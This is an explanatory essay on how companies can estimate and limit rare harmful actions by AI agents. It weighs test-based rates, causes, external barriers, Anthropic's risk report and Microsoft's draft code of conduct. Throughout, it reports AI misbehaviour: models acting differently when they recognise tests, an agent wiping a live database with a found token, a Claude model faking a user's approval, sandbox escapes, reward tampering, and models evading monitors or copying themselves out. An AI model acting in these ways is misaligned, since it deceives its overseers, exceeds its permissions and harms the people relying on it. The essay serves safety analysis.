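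A model that can recognise a test when asked does not necessarily reason about being tested while it works. GPT-5.2 classified every transcript from one coding benchmark as a test, but its reasoning during the benchmark never mentioned that its alignment might be under evaluation. In tests for scheming, its reasoning mentioned this possibility in 27% of samples, compared with 0.018% in real use. Awareness of being tested is therefore the biggest problem in the tests meant to reveal bad dispositions.

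*where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that METR, reviewing Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, named evaluation awareness as its main concern with the alignment assessment. METR rated its agreement with the claim that the model can't hide misaligned goals as "Uncertain". When Apollo Research tested Meta's Muse Spark, the model named both Apollo and METR in its reasoning.

Training a model out of its awareness of being tested seems difficult. A speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a short training run for which researchers first discarded every example that mentioned being tested. The model still mentioned tests more often as training went on.

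Test awareness can make a model look better or worse than it is. According to *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, a model may comply with harmful requests more readily if it thinks there are no real consequences. Correcting the result of a recognisable test therefore requires knowing how the model responds to being tested.

Replayed conversations look real to the model, but they seldom contain the rare situations that lead to serious harm. Researchers can construct those situations as often as they like, but the model is then more likely to notice that it is being tested.

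#### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal activity, could help because it doesn't rely on what the model writes. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, such methods showed that Claude Mythos was recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour without any sign of this in its reasoning. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports finding activity associated with test awareness in several open-weight models and steering the models towards or away from that awareness. Steering makes it possible to check whether awareness changes what a model does, which is better evidence than a correlation.

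So far, these methods are better at finding problems researchers already suspect than at showing that nothing is wrong. A probe trained to detect test awareness won't detect recklessness, and finding no sign of a bad goal may only mean that the tools missed it.

Different kinds of evidence that agree are more convincing than any one of them alone. If a model's harmful action recurs in reruns, disappears when researchers change one feature of the situation, and coincides with internal activity that they can manipulate, a stable cause is by far the best explanation. Researchers have no comparable way to show that a model has no harmful dispositions.

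### Do very low rates require an account of causes?

These limits suggest an argument for the disposition-first view. Nobody can measure a rate of 1 in a billion directly, so anyone who claims such a rate must infer it from other evidence. If the inference depends on what causes harmful actions, even someone who cares only about outcomes needs evidence about dispositions.

Knowing the cause can reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose an agent wipes databases only when its login fails while it has access to live data and, according to usage logs, this situation arises in at most one run in a million. To support an overall rate of one in a billion, the company then needs to show only that the agent does harm in at most one in 1,000 of these situations. That would take about 3,000 clean trials instead of three billion. The calculation fails if the agent also wipes databases in any other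 situation.

Statistical extrapolation still requires an assumption about the model's disposition. Jones and colleagues' method assumes that risk rises smoothly from ordinary queries to the worst ones. Suppose a model always does harm when it meets a trigger that appears in one query in ten million. A sample of 900 queries has about a 0.009% chance of containing the trigger, and the model's responses to the other queries may not reveal it. Relying on the trend therefore means assuming that the model has no disposition to act on such a trigger.

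The argument is right that estimates of very low rates depend on assumptions about causes, but evidence about dispositions may not be good enough to support those assumptions. Suppose researchers are 99% confident that a model has no tendency to cause a certain kind of harm, but think that if it does, it will cause that harm once in 10,000 runs. Ignoring accidents, the expected rate is 0.01 × 0.0001, or 1 in a million, regardless of their other reasons to trust the model.

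The same 99% confidence that the model lacks the tendency is much more useful over a long deployment. A model without the tendency will never do this harm, so the chance of any such harm in a billion runs is only about 1%. A model known to do harm in one run in a million would almost certainly do so at least once in that many runs. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini made the related argument that good engineering practice is evidence that software has no dangerous faults, not evidence for any particular failure rate. They argued that such evidence is especially useful for systems with a long life.

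It is hard to justify 99%. Safety engineers have a poor record with such confident claims. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, notes that expensive analyses that find accidents sufficiently improbable are "so often wrong". And a model with no harmful tendency could still produce a simple harmful action, such as a one-line deletion command, through a rare draw.

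### Testing the barrier instead

People who hold the outcome-first view have a good reply, which is that the low rate doesn't have to come from the model. If a barrier outside the model can stop the action, then

P(harm) = P(the agent attempts the action) × P(the barrier fails, given an attempt)

Suppose the agent never attempts the action in 30,000 runs, and the barrier stops all of 300,000 test attempts. Then, with 95% confidence in each bound, the agent attempts the action at most once in 10,000 runs and the barrier fails at most once in 100,000 attempts. Multiplying the two bounds gives 1 in a billion, with at least 90% confidence, from about 330,000 trials. Testing the barrier can also take little effort, because engineers can send it commands directly without running the agent.

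A barrier can be much simpler than the model it restrains. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop starts from the problem that testing can't show that unsafe failures are rare enough in software such as avionics. Littlewood and Strigini thought in 1993 that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood programs. A rule that rejects every command to delete a backup is a much better candidate for such a proof than a language model is.

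Multiplying the agent's rate of harmful attempts by the barrier's failure rate is valid only if the barrier was tested against attempts like those the agent will make. A barrier may stop 300,000 ordinary deletion commands and still fail against an agent that looks for a forgotten token or an unguarded route. If the agent tends to do that, the barrier's failure rate depends on the agent's disposition, and testing the agent and barrier separately underestimates how often harm will occur. Butler and Finelli warned engineers about the same mistake, multiplying the failure rates of parts that don't fail independently.

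The reply is therefore strongest when the barrier makes the action impossible, as when an agent has no connection to the system it might damage, and weakest when the agent's job includes the dangerous action. A company that uses an agent to make payments can't block all payments, so its barrier has to distinguish legitimate transfers from disastrous ones, and that judgement may be as hard to test as the agent.

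## Which safeguards work whatever the cause, and which depend on it?

A company that can't block all of its agent's payments can still limit what a bad one costs. It can cap the size of each transfer, hold large ones for a day and have a person approve any payment to a new recipient. The company can use these measures without knowing whether a bad payment would come from an unlikely token, a misread invoice or a reckless attempt to clear a backlog. It does need to know the cause if it wants to retrain the agent, replace it or rely on a second copy to check its work.

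### Sorting the safeguards

The table shows roughly how common safeguards perform against a rare draw, a reckless habit and a goal that the model protects from training.

| Safeguard | Rare draw | Reckless habit | Protected goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation, limited permissions, separate backups | Works | Works unless the agent finds another way in | Works unless the agent breaks in |
| Delay before an action takes effect | Works if someone checks in time | Works if someone checks in time | Weaker if the agent hides the action |
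| Human approval | Works if the reviewer pays attention | Weaker if the agent misdescribes the action | Weaker if the agent misdescribes the action |
| Majority vote among several samples | Works well | Fails if most samples agree | Fails if most samples agree |
| Retraining on the failure | Little effect | Works if developers know the trigger | May teach the model to hide the goal |
| Replacing the model | Little effect | Works if the replacement lacks the habit | Works if the replacement lacks the goal |
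| A second copy as checker | Usually works | May approve the same action | May help to conceal it |

Isolation, delays and human approval limit what an action can do, while the other safeguards try to change the model or second-guess its decisions. But even these barriers need to be stronger against an agent that looks for a way around them than against one that makes a mistake. One Claude model passed an approval check by quoting an approval its user had never written, so approvals need to reach the software through a channel the agent can't write to. A company that doesn't know the cause of a harmful action has to build for the worst cause it considers plausible, which costs more.

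Knowing the cause can therefore save money. If a company had good evidence that its agent's only problem was rare bad samples, it could sample each deletion decision twice and go ahead only if both samples favored deleting. This check is cheap, but it would do little to stop a habit of harmful deletions.

### What to do after one deletion

If an agent deletes a customer's live database, the company should cut off the agent's access, restore the data, cancel the credential the agent used and save the full transcript, whatever the cause. It can then rerun the agent in a simulated copy of the system, starting just before the deletion.

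If the agent repeats the deletion in 1 of 10,000 reruns, the deletion was a rare outcome from that point, with a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. Retraining on this one command would achieve little, and replacing the model isn't clearly worthwhile, since the replacement will have its own rare bad outputs.

The company still can't ignore the problem, because if its agents reach similar points 50,000 times a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means five deletions a day. It should remove the agents' permission to delete live data or, where the job needs that permission, require a second sample and a delay.

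If the agent repeats the deletion in 8 of 10 reruns, the true rate in that situation is probably between 44% and 97%. The company should then take the agent off every job where the situation might arise, even before finding the exact trigger. It should also warn the model's developer, because other customers' agents may well do the same.

The next step is to change one feature of the situation at a time. If the deletions stop when the company labels the database as live, the agent was probably mistaken about what it was deleting, and clearer labels should help. If the agent still deletes the database in 8 of 10 reruns, labels won't help, and recklessness is a better explanation. Replacing the model then makes sense, but only after testing the replacement in the same situation. Every production Claude model that Anthropic tested at a login screen went looking for credentials, so switching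 from one to another might have changed very little.

The company should also rerun the job from the beginning. It might find that the agent deletes the database once in 10,000 complete runs but 8 times in 10 when rerun from the last step. That would mean something unlikely happened earlier in the run, such as the agent labelling the live database as a test copy. If the chance of deletion jumped at a single step, the company can find that step by testing from the middle of the transcript, then from the middle of the half that contains the jump, and so on. A transcript of 200 steps needs about eight such tests. The best fix may be to make the agent verify that label, with the limit on deletions as a backup.

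### Managing access instead of motives

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a policy proposal from Apollo Research, apply the outcome-first view to loss of control, meaning situations in which people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system. They set aside what they call intrinsic factors, a model's capabilities and propensities, because researchers don't yet understand well enough how these contribute to loss of control. They concentrate on three things people can manage from outside:

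- The deployment context is the system's intended use and the environment in which it operates.
- Affordances are the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that the system has available.
- Permissions are the authorisations it has to make use of them.

In the PocketOS deletion, the context was routine coding work for a company whose customers relied on live data. The agent's affordances included a cloud provider's controls and a token it could find, and the token carried permission to delete production volumes. Stix and colleagues would have the company ask whether the context is high-stakes, whether the agent needs each affordance, and what the worst outcome is that each could enable. The company would then reduce permissions to the minimum the task requires, which security engineers call the principle of least privilege.

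The proposal ranks outcomes by severity and by persistence, or how hard the harm is to interrupt. A *deviation* does limited damage and is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. *Strict* loss of control causes permanent harm of the greatest severity, such as human extinction. The PocketOS deletion would count as a deviation.

Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to lead people to give AI systems more access, until society reaches a "state of vulnerability" in which a system has, or could get, enough access to cause loss of control if something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or a "pure malfunction" without it. They argue that solving alignment would not remove the danger, because malfunctions would still occasionally happen, so society would have to keep using deployment limits, monitoring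 and emergency plans indefinitely to prevent a disaster.

Stix and colleagues make a theoretical argument and don't estimate how likely any of their scenarios is. Their framework also depends partly on dispositions. They advise people to prepare for advanced systems that manipulate users into granting more access, and the preparation needed depends on whether a system is inclined to try. Reviewing the context can also give false reassurance. PocketOS's agent was working in a test environment, which many reviewers would have rated as low-stakes, but the danger came from what the agent could reach from there.

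### How Anthropic combines the two questions

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) examines both how likely a bad disposition is and how well the company's safeguards would contain one. It covers Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, which Anthropic doesn't plan to release.

Anthropic defines misalignment as "a latent property of a specific computation performed by a model". A computation is misaligned if it influences the output, or plausibly could, and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. The definition therefore covers scheming even when the output looks harmless, and excludes honest mistakes no matter how much damage they do.

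Misalignment is *pervasive* if it occurs over a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing would be expected to reveal it. It is *context-dependent* if it needs conditions narrow enough for tests to miss, which makes it a kind of rare situation. It is *known* if there is reason to think it exists. For each kind, Anthropic breaks the risk down as

risk = P(misalignment occurs) × expected harm if it does × share of that harm not prevented

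The first factor mostly concerns disposition, and the last mostly concerns barriers. A known fault can be highly probable and still add little risk if the other two factors are small.

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's claim about it | Would safeguards prevent catastrophic harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |
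| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |

Anthropic also claims that its list of eight threats is sufficient and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. The threats include sabotage of safety research, poisoned training data for later models, and a model copying itself to outside computers.

Most of the argument depends on a further claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the abilities a model would need to plan and act against its overseers without leaving visible signs. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. It also acknowledges that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

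Anthropic treats reversible threats separately from irreversible ones. For reversible threats, it argues that a model would have to try often enough to get caught. Suppose monitoring catches 30% of attempts at some harmful act. If a model has to make 20 attempts before it does serious damage, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.7²⁰, or 99.9%, and people can then repair what it has done so far. If the first attempt can do permanent damage, the same monitoring misses it 70% of the time. Anthropic concentrates on two irreversible threats, a model that copies itself out of the company and a rogue copy that keeps running inside it.

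In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz is unconvinced that Anthropic could limit the harm after a model had copied itself out of the company's systems. He also doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than the pervasive kind, because the model might misbehave only when it is confident nobody is testing it or when it has a lot to gain. This seems right, since a fault that appears only when the stakes are high has a low average rate but occurs when it can do the most harm. Mowshowitz also objects to counting on safeguards against unknown pervasive misalignment, because people who have missed such a widespread fault are unlikely to have guarded against it.

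In August, Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) had called this area of risk "sabotage". The claims in the August edition, taken at face value, would still support "very low", but Anthropic chose the higher rating because it had become less certain of them.

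In METR's October review of this part of the document, Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions when the company reviewed their text. Anthropic's feedback led to minor changes, mostly in wording. Reviewers who rely on a company's own account can check whether its conclusions follow from the evidence it presents, but not whether that evidence is complete. METR expects different terms for future reviews.

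On the outcome-first view, the biggest gap in Anthropic's calculation is that it excludes honest mistakes. If an agent misreads a label and destroys something irreplaceable, the calculation doesn't count that harm. This is reasonable in an estimate of misalignment risk, but a company deciding what to connect an agent to also needs an estimate of the risk from honest mistakes.

### The changes of 31 August

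Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's response to the summer's break-ins and treats them as failures of both security and alignment.

Many of the changes would help whatever the cause. Anthropic had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, so it added monitoring that can stop a run in progress and moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation. Outside testers must now keep cybersecurity exercises off the internet by default and verify this before each one. In security work that mostly predates the incidents, the company also cut back standing access to model weights and customer data.

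Some of the new rules for testers depend on a diagnosis of the cause. Testers must confirm that an exercise is solvable, because agents that can't finish a task often look for other ways to complete it. They must also phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"), because a description can turn out to be false, as it did in the incidents.

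Anthropic also tried to fix the training that produces such behaviour. In February, it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began writing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks and rewards for cheating. It reinstated the flagged environments only after they were repaired.

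To test the effects of training environments that allow cheating, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real ones. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. It misbehaved more than it did before this training, and more than several public Claude models. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce long sequences of harmful actions. It doesn't show how much that cause contributed to the summer's incidents, and Anthropic thinks it was only part of the explanation.

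The two kinds of safeguard are hard to keep apart because a barrier used during training can change the disposition of the model it restrains. When Anthropic added monitoring to its training environments, it had to adapt the monitor so that training wouldn't reward the model for evading it.

### A rule that the model must fail the task

Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* would require a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, and it ranks human control above finishing the task (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). Microsoft released the 37-page draft on 14 September and intends it to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). The company is asking for comments on the draft (Woollacott, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more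 control over AI development*, 2026).

The rule directly addresses recklessness. It would do little about a harmful action that was just an unlikely sample from the model's possible outputs, and it can't help when a model doesn't realise that a rule applies, as when Opus 4.7 decided that it was authorised to enter a company's systems. The rule also needs support from the surrounding software, such as the working quit command that the early Opus 4.6 model lacked.

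Failing more often costs money. Suppose the rule makes an agent give up unnecessarily on 2% of its tasks and each of these failures costs $50, so the rule costs $1 per task on average. If it prevents a $10 million disaster that would otherwise happen once in 100,000 tasks, it saves an average of $100 per task and is clearly worth having. If the disaster would happen only once in 10 million tasks, the rule saves $1 per task and breaks even.

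### What aviation and nuclear engineering can lend

Other industries have long experience of systems that must not fail. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has argued that AI developers should adopt their practices, including detailed written specifications. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who used to work alongside engineers building missile guidance systems and a solar probe, replies in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*

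In Byrnes's account, such engineers start out knowing exactly what the system should do in every situation they care about, and which conditions it will meet. They build models that predict its overall performance from the tolerances of its parts. They then run tests that produce large amounts of data and compare the data with the predictions, because a mismatch can reveal something nobody had thought of. Many AI safety tests return only a pass or a fail, which loses most of this information.

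Byrnes thinks the approach fails at the first step for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work, because nobody can specify in advance what it should do. Engineers can specify that a sensor must report a quantity at set intervals with limited noise, but nobody could have written down in 1994 what Jeff Bezos should do each day to build Amazon. An AI that could do such work would be valuable because nobody would have to specify it.

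One reply is to specify only what the system must *not* do. A commenter recommends the methods of Nancy Leveson, who works on preventing industrial accidents. Engineers using these methods identify unwanted outcomes and the states in which they could occur, then design the system to stay out of those states. Byrnes objects that a capable AI will find loopholes in any list of prohibitions it must follow literally, and that nobody knows how to make an AI reliably follow the intent behind them.

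This objection is strong for rules that the model has to interpret, and weaker for limits that other software enforces. Nuclear reactors shut down automatically when certain measurements pass a limit, whatever the cause. Similarly, a bank can block any agent from transferring more than a set amount in a day, even though it couldn't specify everything a good financial agent should do. Such limits work best for today's agents with narrow jobs. They would help much less with an AI that runs a whole company, where a disastrous decision might look like an ordinary one.

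Another commenter suggests aiming first for very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as resisting certain kinds of hacking 99.99% of the time. Byrnes answers that a car can be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry track and still fail in cold rain. Engineers can predict how it will perform in the rain only if they understand how it works. For AGI, Byrnes suspects that the specification and the tests would have to cover its motivation or disposition rather than its individual actions. Byrnes doesn't know how to write such a specification, but considers it necessary because an AI's first chance to seize power irreversibly may also be the first real test. If this argument is right, high-reliability engineering supports focusing on disposition at least as much as it supports focusing on outcomes.

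### What the safeguards cost

Human approval becomes less reliable the more often people have to give it. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and one request in 10,000 is harmful. The reviewer will see a harmful request about once every 50 days, and could approve everything without reading it and still be right 99.99% of the time. Automated monitors have a similar problem. If a monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless actions and one action in a million is harmful, it will produce about 1,000 false alarms for every harmful action.

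Anthropic had a version of this problem with its training environments. It reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer.

Asking for approval less often helps because the reviewer can read each request properly. If only 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample of tool calls, a company that requires approval for those alone would reduce 200 requests a day to one or two. This reduction depends on people labelling irreversible actions correctly, which they often fail to do.

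Safeguards can also slow development and make products less useful. During its security push, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. A commenter on Byrnes's post who worked on large cloud systems says that beyond about 99.9% reliability, each further improvement requires far more money and a far greater loss of features and flexibility than the last. Companies under competitive pressure may therefore loosen their controls after a long period without accidents, even though that record is weak evidence against a failure that would affect every copy of a model at once.

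Calling a failure an accident can also be harmful if it ends the investigation too soon. Anthropic's first diagnosis of its incidents suggested sealing the test environments. That would not have changed how Mythos 5 tended to behave when someone deliberately connected it to the internet, as AISI did. Anthropic notes that such access was then standard in AISI's cybersecurity tests but no longer is.
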